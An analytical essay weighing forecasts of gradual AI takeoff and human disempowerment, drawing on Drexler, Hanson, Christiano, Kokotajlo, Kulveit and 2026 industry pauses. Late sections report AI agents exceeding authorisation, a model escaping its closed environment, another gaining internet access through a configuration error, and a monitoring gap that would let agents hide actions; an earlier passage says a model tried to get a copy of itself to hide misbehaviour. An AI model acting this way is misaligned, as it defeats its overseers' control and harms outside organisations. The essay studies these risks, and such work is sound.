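Hanson answers with the economics of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms, which many people still find plausible. Economists have found that a firm does better making something itself when the work needs tight coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and buying it otherwise. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson says most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks people who worry about AI make the same mistake about software, since large programs have always needed a lot of internal structure. If giant AI firms are the danger, he would start by removing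 what favours large firms, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

The comparison is helpful, but one of the main difficulties of running a large firm is coordinating people who know different things, and a model that has learned many subjects has less of this difficulty. In Drexler's translation example, too, if knowing chemistry and history improves translations, there is a good reason to put all that knowledge into one system. The knowledge could still serve a narrow task, as he says, but the system could easily do other tasks as well.

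### Would customers pay for agents anyway?

A company might prefer an AI that acts by itself to one that keeps asking for approval. Alexander imagines a service that studies past attempts to get paperclips and suggests plans that help a person make them 10 percent more effectively. A general agent could do much better, so he expects pressure to build one. He writes that Drexler disagrees and that he doesn't understand Drexler's reasons.

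Several people referred Alexander to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that an AI allowed to act will be worth more to its owner than one that can only advise, because waiting for a person is slow. He also expects the acting AI to become more intelligent, since the skills that help an AI choose actions also help it choose what to learn from and think about. Alexander similarly wonders whether AI can keep improving without something like the human ability to direct attention at every level, from where to look to which book to read.

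Drexler accepts agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, and counts them among his services. He also accepts that the need for speed will push some decisions to AI, as it has in missile guidance and share trading. But he thinks long-term strategy depends more on quality than on speed. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for very swift counterattacks. An AI that can make an excellent decision can instead offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could skim them and choose by instinct.

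The reply is convincing for decisions that people have time to examine. It is weaker when a rival is moving quickly, because a leader who picks by gut feeling from a list nobody has checked has little control. The reply also assumes that customers know what they want made. Someone who just wants to be richer might prefer to tell an agent to earn money by any legal means. *Reframing superintelligence* calls such agents money-maximizers, describes them as a particularly difficult problem, and says that people may well build them.

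### Services that combine, and people who misuse them

A group of harmless services might behave like a dangerous agent once they work together. Drexler accepts this possibility and says there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. One commenter on Alexander's review expected the problem to appear first in financial trading, because a trading system's decisions change the market that supplies its next training data, and several such systems might begin to coordinate. Another commenter, a doctoral student researching the subject, replied that developers can build systems that ignore the long-term effects of their actions. He still considered accidental agents an important possibility, though still a hypothetical one at the time.

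To keep services from colluding, Drexler would give them different knowledge and jobs, reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work, and not let them remember earlier encounters. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide its misbehaviour. That setup was almost the opposite of what Drexler recommends, so the incident doesn't refute him, but it does show that his conditions don't arise automatically. A company that builds all its services from one general model may have to work hard to make the inspector differ from the system it inspects. Drexler argued in 2023 that training and prompting can make copies different enough, but he had little evidence about how well this works against a deceptive model.

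In Drexler's model, people can misuse AI services without any collusion. Criminals and hostile armies can order services like anyone else, and companies can order products that harm the people who enjoy them, such as highly addictive games. He offers no general remedy for harmful products that people want, and says the questions they raise may be intractable. To counter criminals and dangerous agents, he relies mainly on giving defenders better services. He expects somebody to build a general, self-modifying agent eventually unless others actively prevent it, but by then the world could have very capable services for detecting and containing it.

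That defence requires people to prepare early and to give the defenders far more resources than any attacker has. In a foom there would be no time for this, since the agent would appear in a world without comparable AI. Drexler's version is more hopeful because many capable systems would exist before such an agent appeared. But whoever controls the security services would have enormous power, and defensive measures can look like an attack to others.

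### How the model compares with AI in 2026

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. He had pictured systems that each provided a specialised service, but a single general model can translate, write code and explain the law. He acknowledged in 2023 that language models were unlike anything he had expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also describes GPT-4 as more unified than his writing had suggested. One participant thought Yudkowsky's 2017 picture, of neural networks building on one another's work and partly modifying themselves, was looking more prophetic.

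Drexler also conceded that language models had weakened, but not decisively, his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build. He thought companies would probably develop such agents even if other services made them less valuable. Companies have since built them, and in the coding agents that AI companies now use heavily, a general model does much of the work that he had divided among separate systems.

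His account of AI research has held up better. Companies use AI to write training code, generate data and judge other models' output, and people still choose much of what to work on. Whole research organisations use each generation of models to help build the next, rather than one program rewriting itself. Learning has also stayed mostly separate from doing. A company trains a model, tests it and releases it, and millions of people then use the same version, though some products keep notes about their users.

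Drexler now places more emphasis on how people combine general models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of his essays, he says that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" products organise AI around particular tasks. A product might send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one, then have a third model check the answer. In June 2025, Drexler went further in *AI Prospects* and described being a generalist as just another specialised role. On this view, the general model that plans a project is one component among others.

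However, the components may not stay separate. *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how advances that firms make in combined systems can feed into later general models. If developers first get good results by having one model plan and another check, they may train the next model to do both. People would then no longer be able to inspect what passes between the two steps.

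Drexler's model is so flexible that it is hard to say how much of this counts against him. A coding agent that finishes a task and stops could count as one of his services, and so could the general model behind it. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says he mainly wants readers to notice what people could build and isn't straightforwardly predicting what they will build. It also lists questions he says little about, including when people would want agents and what happens if only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Anyone using his model to forecast whether humans will stay in charge would need to answer both.

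His claim that people gain little by handing over broad goals is easier to test, and the market for agents is evidence against it. Customers pay for AI that can work for hours without asking them anything. In the drug example, people make decisions at five of the six stages. An agent that took the request and returned a molecule ready for patients would leave them only the first decision and the last two. Developers could make the agent stop and ask in between, but every stop takes time, and a company whose competitors skip the stops will be tempted to skip them too.

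## Can people keep power once their work is not needed?

If companies keep removing human checks and machines end up doing nearly all the work, people will have little left to sell and will live on what they own or what their governments give them. Hanson's emulation economy and the world of *Gradual Disempowerment* both reach this point, and Christiano's and Drexler's accounts could reach it too. Hanson thinks humans as a group would do well there. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would lose their influence first and perhaps their livelihoods later, because firms and governments would no longer get anything from them.

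### Living on property and pensions

Humans own nearly all of the world's capital, and in an economy that doubles every year or two, even a small share of that capital would soon be worth a fortune. Hanson thinks the owners could afford the agency rents they would have to pay. He proposes that people who own nothing buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs.

A fire insurer pays for one burnt house with premiums from thousands of other owners, but everyone insured against mass job loss would claim at once. The insurer would need assets that gain value when jobs disappear, such as shares in the companies that make the machines that replace workers. Suppose a policy gives its holder shares now worth $20,000 if most jobs vanish within 20 years, and nothing otherwise. If investors put the chance at one in ten and expected the shares to be worth the same either way, the policy would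 cost about $2,000. In practice it would cost more, because the shares would be worth more if the jobs vanished. People would also have to buy before job losses looked likely, and those who need the insurance most have the least money to spend on it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, rely more on governments. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the answer. They agree that wages will collapse but expect most people to end up far richer. Most families own a house or a pension fund, and Barnett and his coauthors think even a small amount of capital will pay for a comfortable retirement.

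Barnett and colleagues compare a fully automated economy to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens the other 6 percent. Only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. They can retire as early as 50, with a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month. Under full automation, machines would replace the migrants, and every human would be in the position of a citizen. If American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, Barnett and colleagues calculate that the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. These payments would total about $40 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces now.

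Barnett and colleagues point to the growth of welfare states as a sign that governments would support people whose work is no longer needed. In developed countries, public social spending has grown from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. Much of it goes to people who do little paid work, such as pensioners, disabled people and parents of young children. Barnett and colleagues also cite child labour, which families gave up once machines had made them rich enough to manage without children's wages. They doubt that the rich could block redistribution, since the rich would otherwise have abolished progressive taxes long ago.

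Pensions are good evidence that governments don't support people only for their work. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to become pensioners. Children who went to school instead of working in the fields later became more productive workers. Social spending also grew over a century in which governments became richer and still needed workers and soldiers, so the trend alone can't show whether the wealth or the need for people mattered. Barnett and colleagues call the risk of destitution quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but fewer than a fifth of the world's people live in high-income countries.

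Qatar's citizens show that people can live very well while foreigners do most of the work, but they are a poor example of people keeping political power, because Qatar is a hereditary monarchy in which the emir makes the main decisions. They also have protection that owners of machines might lack. The state can deport a migrant who makes trouble, and humans run its army and police.

### Rich with a shrinking share

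Suppose humans start out owning all capital, and their share shrinks by 5 percent a year (an invented figure) because they spend more than the machines do or lose money through bad management. Suppose also that the economy and its capital grow at a continuous rate of 45 percent a year, as in the fully automated case of Hanson's 2001 model.

| Years | Size of the economy | Human share of capital | Human wealth |
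|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 60% | 54 |
| 20 | 8,100 | 36% | 2,900 |
| 30 | 730,000 | 21% | 157,000 |

Humans lose their majority share of capital after 13.5 years. By then they are already more than 200 times as rich as when they owned everything, and many of them might not notice or care. After 20 years they hold about 36 percent of capital but are about 2,900 times as rich as at the start.

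These people could buy almost any amount of what machines can make, but nobody can make more land. For anything in fixed supply, how much a buyer can get depends more on their share of total wealth than on the amount they have. If humans and machines all spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans would end up with 36 percent of it after 20 years and 21 percent after 30.

Growth of 45 percent a year must also end eventually, while the human share could keep shrinking. If growth stopped after 20 years and humans kept losing 5 percent of their share each year, they would become 5 percent poorer each year and fall back to their starting wealth in about 155 years. Hanson's optimism is therefore justified as long as the economy grows faster than the human share shrinks. After that, people need some way to stop the losses.

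It is less clear how much power 36 percent of the world's capital would give people. A shareholder with 36 percent of a company often controls it, because thousands of small investors hold the rest and rarely vote together. Humans might also get their way if they acted together and the machines did not. But people do not act together now, and a few very rich people would own much of the human share.

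Some kinds of power can grow for everyone at once, such as the power to cure an illness or live where you like. But one party can get a larger say in laws and wars only if others get a smaller one. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that anyone who claims humans would be disempowered by AI systems that actively seize power must show both that the systems might gain vast power and that their gain would come at humans' expense. Hanson can fairly ask people who forecast a gradual change to show the same.

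### Why firms, governments and culture serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do now partly because people vote, sue, and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without them. People would lose this second kind of influence if institutions no longer needed their work, even if no laws changed.

Firms need workers, who spend their wages, so firms do well by making things people want. If machines do the work, the best customers may be other firms that want electricity and chips. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even dictators have to keep some of their people content. A government that taxed AI companies for its income and used machines as police would have much less to fear from its people. Until now, stories, religions and political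 ideas have had to spread through human minds, and those that ruined their believers tended to spread less far. Once AI systems write and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good.

Some writers call the political part of this problem the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse", economists' term for the neglect of citizens in oil states. Rulers invest in schools and hospitals partly because an educated, healthy population makes the country richer and stronger, and AI would weaken that motive. Norway is a hopeful exception that has used its oil money to provide for its people, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its example suggests that people should secure their political rights while governments still need their work.

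The three changes could also reinforce one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It warns that governments would have less reason to represent their citizens just as AI gave governments unprecedented influence over how citizens think and behave, which would make it harder for people to organise. In a hypothetical case, a parliament wants to limit how much farmland data centres can take over. The companies that own the data centres pay most of the country's taxes and threaten to move abroad. The AI systems that write the government's economic forecasts predict a crash, and AI systems also produce most of what voters read about the proposal. The parliament drops the plan, the companies grow, and the next attempt is harder. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and every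 AI system involved may be doing what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions won't be enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of their co-authors, explained the political argument to Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. In his view, Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because educated, free citizens built stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If everybody lived on a government payment, one group could get more only by persuading the government to give another group less. He compared the groups to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He also thinks governments tolerate protest partly because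 most people have to be at work. He expects that if 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing else to do, governments would have to restrict protest or collapse.

Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but parts of his argument are weak. He concedes that people could campaign together for larger payments to everyone, and in an economy growing 45 percent a year, the government could raise every payment and still keep more for itself. His history is also incomplete, because slave owners needed the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work or leave, so the past looks less reassuring than he suggests. This doesn't support Barnett and colleagues either, since people whose work nobody needs gain no leverage by refusing to do it.

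### Who would protect human property?

Owners can live without working only if somebody enforces their claims. Duvenaud doubts that a small number of humans would keep real control of an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's if they produced nothing and didn't understand it. He compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had all the political connections and could see the factories going up. They still mostly missed out on the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He adds that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, and many ended up as figureheads.

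Aristocrats and kings lost their power, but many of them stayed rich. The Grosvenor family, which owned the fields that became some of the most expensive parts of London, is still among the richest in Britain. Modern kings still have palaces, though they have no say over the budget. These examples are better evidence that people can lose control and stay rich than that they will lose everything. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

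He expects the worst danger to come late. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them, with little pressure on anyone to take more from them. Eventually land or energy would become scarce. An acre that supports a family could also power computers running millions of virtual beings, and the government might come to see the family as selfish or "criminally decadent". Whether humans ought to make way for such beings is a separate moral question, but legal title would do little to protect the family if the people or machines in charge of the law had already decided that it should give up the land.

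Richard Ngo, who questioned Christiano's story of AI systems turning on people all at once, thinks that economic reasoning tends to hide this kind of weakness. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists usually ask what is rational at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Property rights exist because courts will punish a thief even when the punishment costs society much more than the theft did. Similarly, Britain's defence of the Falkland Islands may have cost more than the islands were worth, but a country that fights for lost territory discourages others from taking any.

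Ngo uses American trade with China as an example of efficiency that reduces autonomy. Buying Chinese goods was cheap, but it left most American military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. People who let machines run the farms, power stations and police would similarly save money in ordinary years but have no alternative in a serious dispute.

Owners could also lose their property even if no one broke the law and courts upheld their right to own it. Ngo describes a community centre that owns its building and needs very little money to operate. If the government taxes land according to its market value, the centre has to pay as much as a business on the same site would, and it may have to close. If machines kept bidding up the price of land, the same tax would force a family to sell its acre.

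Ngo names Hanson and Christiano among the influential people who use economic ideas to forecast the future of AI, but he mostly leaves readers to work out what is wrong with their forecasts. He also grants that such thinkers correctly predicted the spread of AI through society and the enormous investment in it. He suggests that economic forces dominate in the short run, while institutions are fairly stable, and that political forces dominate in the long run. If so, Hanson could be right about the first decades of growth but wrong about what follows.

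Hanson has long argued that even selfish machines would hesitate to rob humans. Machines would need property law to deal with one another, and robbing humans would make every other owner fear being next. But those in power can sometimes single out one group without frightening the rest. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries in the 1530s and took their land, and English property law survived. Many of the land's new owners became firm defenders of their titles. Humans who did no work and lived differently from everyone else in the economy would be easy to single out.

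The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the risk to humans depends on the psychology of the emulations. In his critique *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he expects firms to make emulations of obedient, robot-like people, and thinks humans would then stay in charge of business and politics and become immensely prosperous. If the emulations had ordinary human psychology, he thinks they would probably do terrible things to the humans, because the emulations would vastly outnumber them and do all the work while the humans owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

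Speed makes this worse because, as Caplan points out, even a small risk of conflict in each generation of emulations adds up to a very high risk within one human generation. If emulations run a thousand times as fast as humans and a generation lasts 25 years as they experience it, 40 generations pass in a calendar year. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of turning on humans, the chance of at least one conflict in that year is about 33 percent. Over 25 calendar years, a thousand generations pass, and even a 0.1 percent risk in each adds up to about 63 percent.

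This calculation assumes that every generation faces the same independent risk, but a long peace might create habits and laws that make conflict less likely. Caplan expects conflict to become more likely, because after a few generations the emulations would have a separate identity and mix mainly with one another. His argument may not apply to trained AI systems, which might lack both human resentments and human scruples.

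### Would people notice and fight back?

People who expect to lose their livelihoods and influence are likely to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise provoke strikes or bans long before machines can do everything. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay whose author expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, warns that power may by default end up with a few organisations or with AI itself. But it argues that people and legislators can still choose how much efficiency to give up for safety and individual freedom.

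An account of how people lose power should include their resistance, and Duvenaud's does. He expects mass protest and thinks it would give governments a reason to take away people's freedoms. The outcome would depend on when people acted, because a general strike can stop a country while its power stations need human staff but would achieve nothing once machines run them.

Other critics doubt that people would give up power by accident if they could consult a capable AI that was on their side. Before a company's owners put an AI in charge, they could ask a different AI whether they would still be able to remove it later. If the answer was no, they would have a selfish reason to refuse, and they could do so without other companies' cooperation. Voters could ask the same about a new law. If some organisations still drifted out of human control, everyone else could take them to court.

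A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem that *corrigibility* would solve. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it helps people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI would tell its owners that they were losing control and help them regain it. This is probably the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because their story depends on many people repeatedly making choices that leave them with less power, and good advice should make such choices rarer. But developers would first have to know how to build a corrigible AI, and it would give control only to the people it obeys.

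Competition might also hurt people who take the advice. Imagine two rival groups of equal size, each with its own AI. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other adds that its human members must stay in charge. If human control slows growth from 45 percent a year, compounded continuously, to 43 percent, the careful group will be two thirds the size of its rival after 20 years, a gap it could probably tolerate. If growth slows to 25 percent, the careful group will be less than 2 percent of its rival's size. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends heavily on how much human control slows growth, which neither they nor their critics have measured. Even a much smaller group might survive, since small countries today are seldom conquered just because they are small.

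AI advisers would be unequal too. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A company with AI lawyers could buy thousands of times as much thinking as its opponent. Its AI systems could all work towards one plan, while the advisers of a million customers would each serve a different person with different aims. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising a coup or an effective protest. An adviser that always obeyed the law might warn its user that they were losing power but refuse to help if the only effective remedy was illegal.

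The argument from advisers is more convincing as a reason to think some humans will keep power than as a reason to think most people will. Shareholders, officials and heads of government want to keep their power, and they would have the best AI, so it seems plausible that some of them would succeed. People with no shares and no job might still have little influence over them. If a few thousand people commanded all the machines, humans would still be in control, but nearly everyone would have lost the kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues want to protect.

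### How people use AI advice now

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that AI advice weakens people's control over their own lives. They used software to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, so that they didn't have to read users' messages. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Because they could rarely tell from a conversation what the user did afterwards, they mostly measured how likely the conversation was to disempower the user.

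Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research, says that in the vast majority of cases AI's influence on personal matters is helpful and often empowering. But even a low rate can affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, and one in two thousand were this serious, that would be 400,000 serious conversations a week.

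In extreme cases, some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and to tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent what it wrote with little or no change. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some users later regretted what they had sent and said things such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They saw this in conversations that users had chosen to rate, so the increase could reflect a change in who submits ratings or in how much users trust AI. Two new Claude models were released around the time of the increase, but the data aren't enough to tell whether they caused it.

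The results reveal little about whether humans as a group are losing power. A person could lose a job and all political influence without ever receiving bad advice from a chatbot, and could let an AI write their love letters without losing the right to vote. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom (including Duvenaud) also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe humanity's loss of power as more permanent and widespread than anything they measured. They suggest that the harms they studied could still contribute to it. Before machines replace people outright, people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If AI subtly changes what these teams produce, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it.

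The study is more directly relevant to the hope that AI advisers will protect people. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation, and Anthropic and other companies use ratings of this kind to train their models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic-style training might use. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. A good adviser would have to tell people when they were handing over too much control, and its developer would have to keep it doing so even if customers gave higher ratings to a rival that just told them what to do.

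## Does slower change leave time to correct course?

A society that changes gradually has more chances to notice its mistakes than one transformed in a week by runaway AI self-improvement. Hanson thinks this makes most preparation for AI premature. Christiano also expects AI to advance in many steps and across many systems, but he wrote in 2019 that he would be scared even if the world had several years to react.

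### Hanson's case for waiting

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI will deserve a good deal of effort at some point, but he thought 2019 was too soon. He argued that people will know more later about how AI systems work, who buys them and on what terms, and that money saved now will buy more research then. He thinks useful work on a technology's dangers usually starts from concrete designs, and he expects clear signs of trouble before it is too late to act on them. If the transition lasts about a decade, as he projects from past growth, there should be plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal AI that doesn't do what its owners want.

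Hanson accepted that foom would be an exception. If AI will arrive all at once on an unknown date, about two centuries away on average, the chance that it arrives next year is about one in 200. Nobody would get a second chance to prepare, so the work should start now. If AI instead arrives through many small steps, and most of them still lie ahead, the chance of finishing next year is close to zero. Hanson noticed that people were moving away from foom, but he had not heard many other reasons for starting early. He said that even Christiano's essay argued that the outcome might be bad without showing that anyone had to act long in advance.

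He thinks starting early also has drawbacks. People who hear false alarms for decades may ignore a real one. He believes that rules prompted by fear of nuclear disasters have kept nuclear power from fulfilling most of its potential for seventy years, and he worries that similar fears could stop AI progress altogether instead of delaying it.

Hanson's argument depends heavily on how far away human-level AI is. At 5 percent interest, money saved for a century grows about 130-fold, but money saved for five years grows by only 28 percent. He says people should build up a research field just before they need it, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Someone who expects it within ten years could accept his reasoning and conclude the field should already exist. One of his own recommendations, insurance against mass job loss, also has to be in place before clear signs appear.

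### Why several years may be too few

Christiano replies that a few extra years may pass without anyone using them to correct course if people never agree that something has gone wrong and any country that slows down falls behind. In *What failure looks like*, he expects people to understand in general terms that automated systems could fail together, but to struggle to say how large the danger is. Reducing it may also be expensive, so governments may wait for a clear warning before they act.

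If companies are good at catching small failures, they will fix each one before it does much harm, so there may be no medium-sized disaster to warn people before the one they cannot recover from. Learning from small failures usually makes things safer. Airlines, for example, became very safe partly by investigating near misses, which often have the same causes as crashes. But people may learn little from the failure of one AI system about what would happen if thousands failed during the same crisis.

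A clear warning can also lead to the wrong response. One participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts gave covid-19 as an example. Governments were alarmed, but they never discussed many of the measures that people in the participant's circle would have taken at once.

People also disagree about which signs to watch. Hanson tracks AI's share of the economy, which is still small. In a debate with him, Shapira said that he tracks how many kinds of problems AI can solve and how well, and that AI is advancing very quickly by that measure. Shapira's measure would give an earlier warning, but it would also have raised more false alarms, since impressive demonstrations have often led to little.

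A decade would feel much longer to emulations running a thousand times faster than humans. If a parliament took eighteen months to pass a law, the emulations would experience a wait of about 1,500 years, so they would presumably write their own laws instead. Their society might correct its mistakes very well, but humans would have little part in that unless humans had set the rules before the emulations became numerous.

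Trained AI systems could also leave humans short of time to correct course. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI far beyond human ability follows within another year. Alexander used to call this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff" but now agrees with Davidson that the name is misleading.

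In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, which helps set the speed of AI development that he is partly describing.

### Can a gradual takeoff still have one winner?

Time would also run short if one company or country gained a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that this could happen even if AI changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the others in technology could probably have conquered them in the industrial era. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

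Nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argued that this was because spies and imitators had decades to copy ideas from whole economies, whereas a single company might keep its ideas secret for the few years it needed.

His critics, including Christiano, doubted that a company could keep its technology to itself without falling behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the income on more research. As Kokotajlo pointed out, investors do support unprofitable AI projects for years, but in a very fast-growing economy, an investor who is rich this year could be poor by the standards of a few years later. Wei Dai suggested that a company could instead sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do much the same when customers send requests to a model that runs on the company's own computers.

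The leader's rivals could also join forces. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely to succeed, because countries rarely all unite against the strongest one, and because a single company could keep secrets from a large alliance more easily than the alliance could keep secrets from the company.

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it knows 300 ideas that its rivals don't. Suppose also that it needs 3,000 secret ideas, a 30-year lead, to dominate them. If research becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, because the field now finds 3,000 ideas in three years. But the leader still has only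 300 secret ideas, a tenth of what it needs, and they now put it less than four months ahead.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader could stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks a lot.

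Kokotajlo still thinks a single winner is possible if research is concentrated enough. He guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. It might not need to fight a government if it could take control of one through lobbying. Christiano agreed that a major country, unlike a company, could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. A country could also fund secret research by taxing a booming economy instead of selling its discoveries.

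The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an estimate by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). By Kokotajlo's corrected reasoning, these leads would shrink further as research sped up, unless one project did much of the research itself. This is fairly good evidence against one company winning, but weaker evidence against one country winning, because a government could merge its companies' projects and stop them from publishing.

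If one country did win, parts of the gradual forecasts would no longer apply. Hanson relies on competition to keep each venture small and to push the price of an emulation's work down to its cost, and a single winner could escape both limits. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to force governments to replace people. A winner could keep people in charge without losing ground to a rival, but nobody could make it do so. Other countries might be able to object effectively only until its lead became decisive, and their own economies could still look normal then.

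Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2040," a plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the plan has the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race. That would also make it harder for either to build a secret lead.

### How companies responded to warnings in 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised, in some cases by accessing other organisations' computers. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI twice stopped some of its work, and Anthropic later delayed some of its own.

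| Start | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Some of OpenAI's training of its newest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Training resumed, and OpenAI moved resources to safety |
| September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects continued; Anthropic may extend the delay |

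Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was running it. The second came after another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming work (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

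Much of this fits what Hanson expected. The trouble appeared in working systems, it did limited damage, and engineers learned things from them that nobody could have worked out in advance. The world also got several medium-sized warnings in 2026, after Christiano had worried that it might get none.

But people outside the company could not confirm that the repairs were good enough. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. Both groups could examine OpenAI's systems only because people had built up the expertise before these incidents, which is a reason not to leave most preparation until trouble appears.

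Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had already called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

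Amodei wants a law that would initially lengthen that wait to 60 to 90 days for every leading company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages others to race by racing itself.

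Six weeks is a short time to solve a hard research problem, but it is between a third and a half of a three- or four-month lead. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano made the same point about countries. The 2026 pauses show that companies will accept some disadvantage, at least for days or weeks, but the pauses are poor evidence of what companies would do if safety required a two-year delay.

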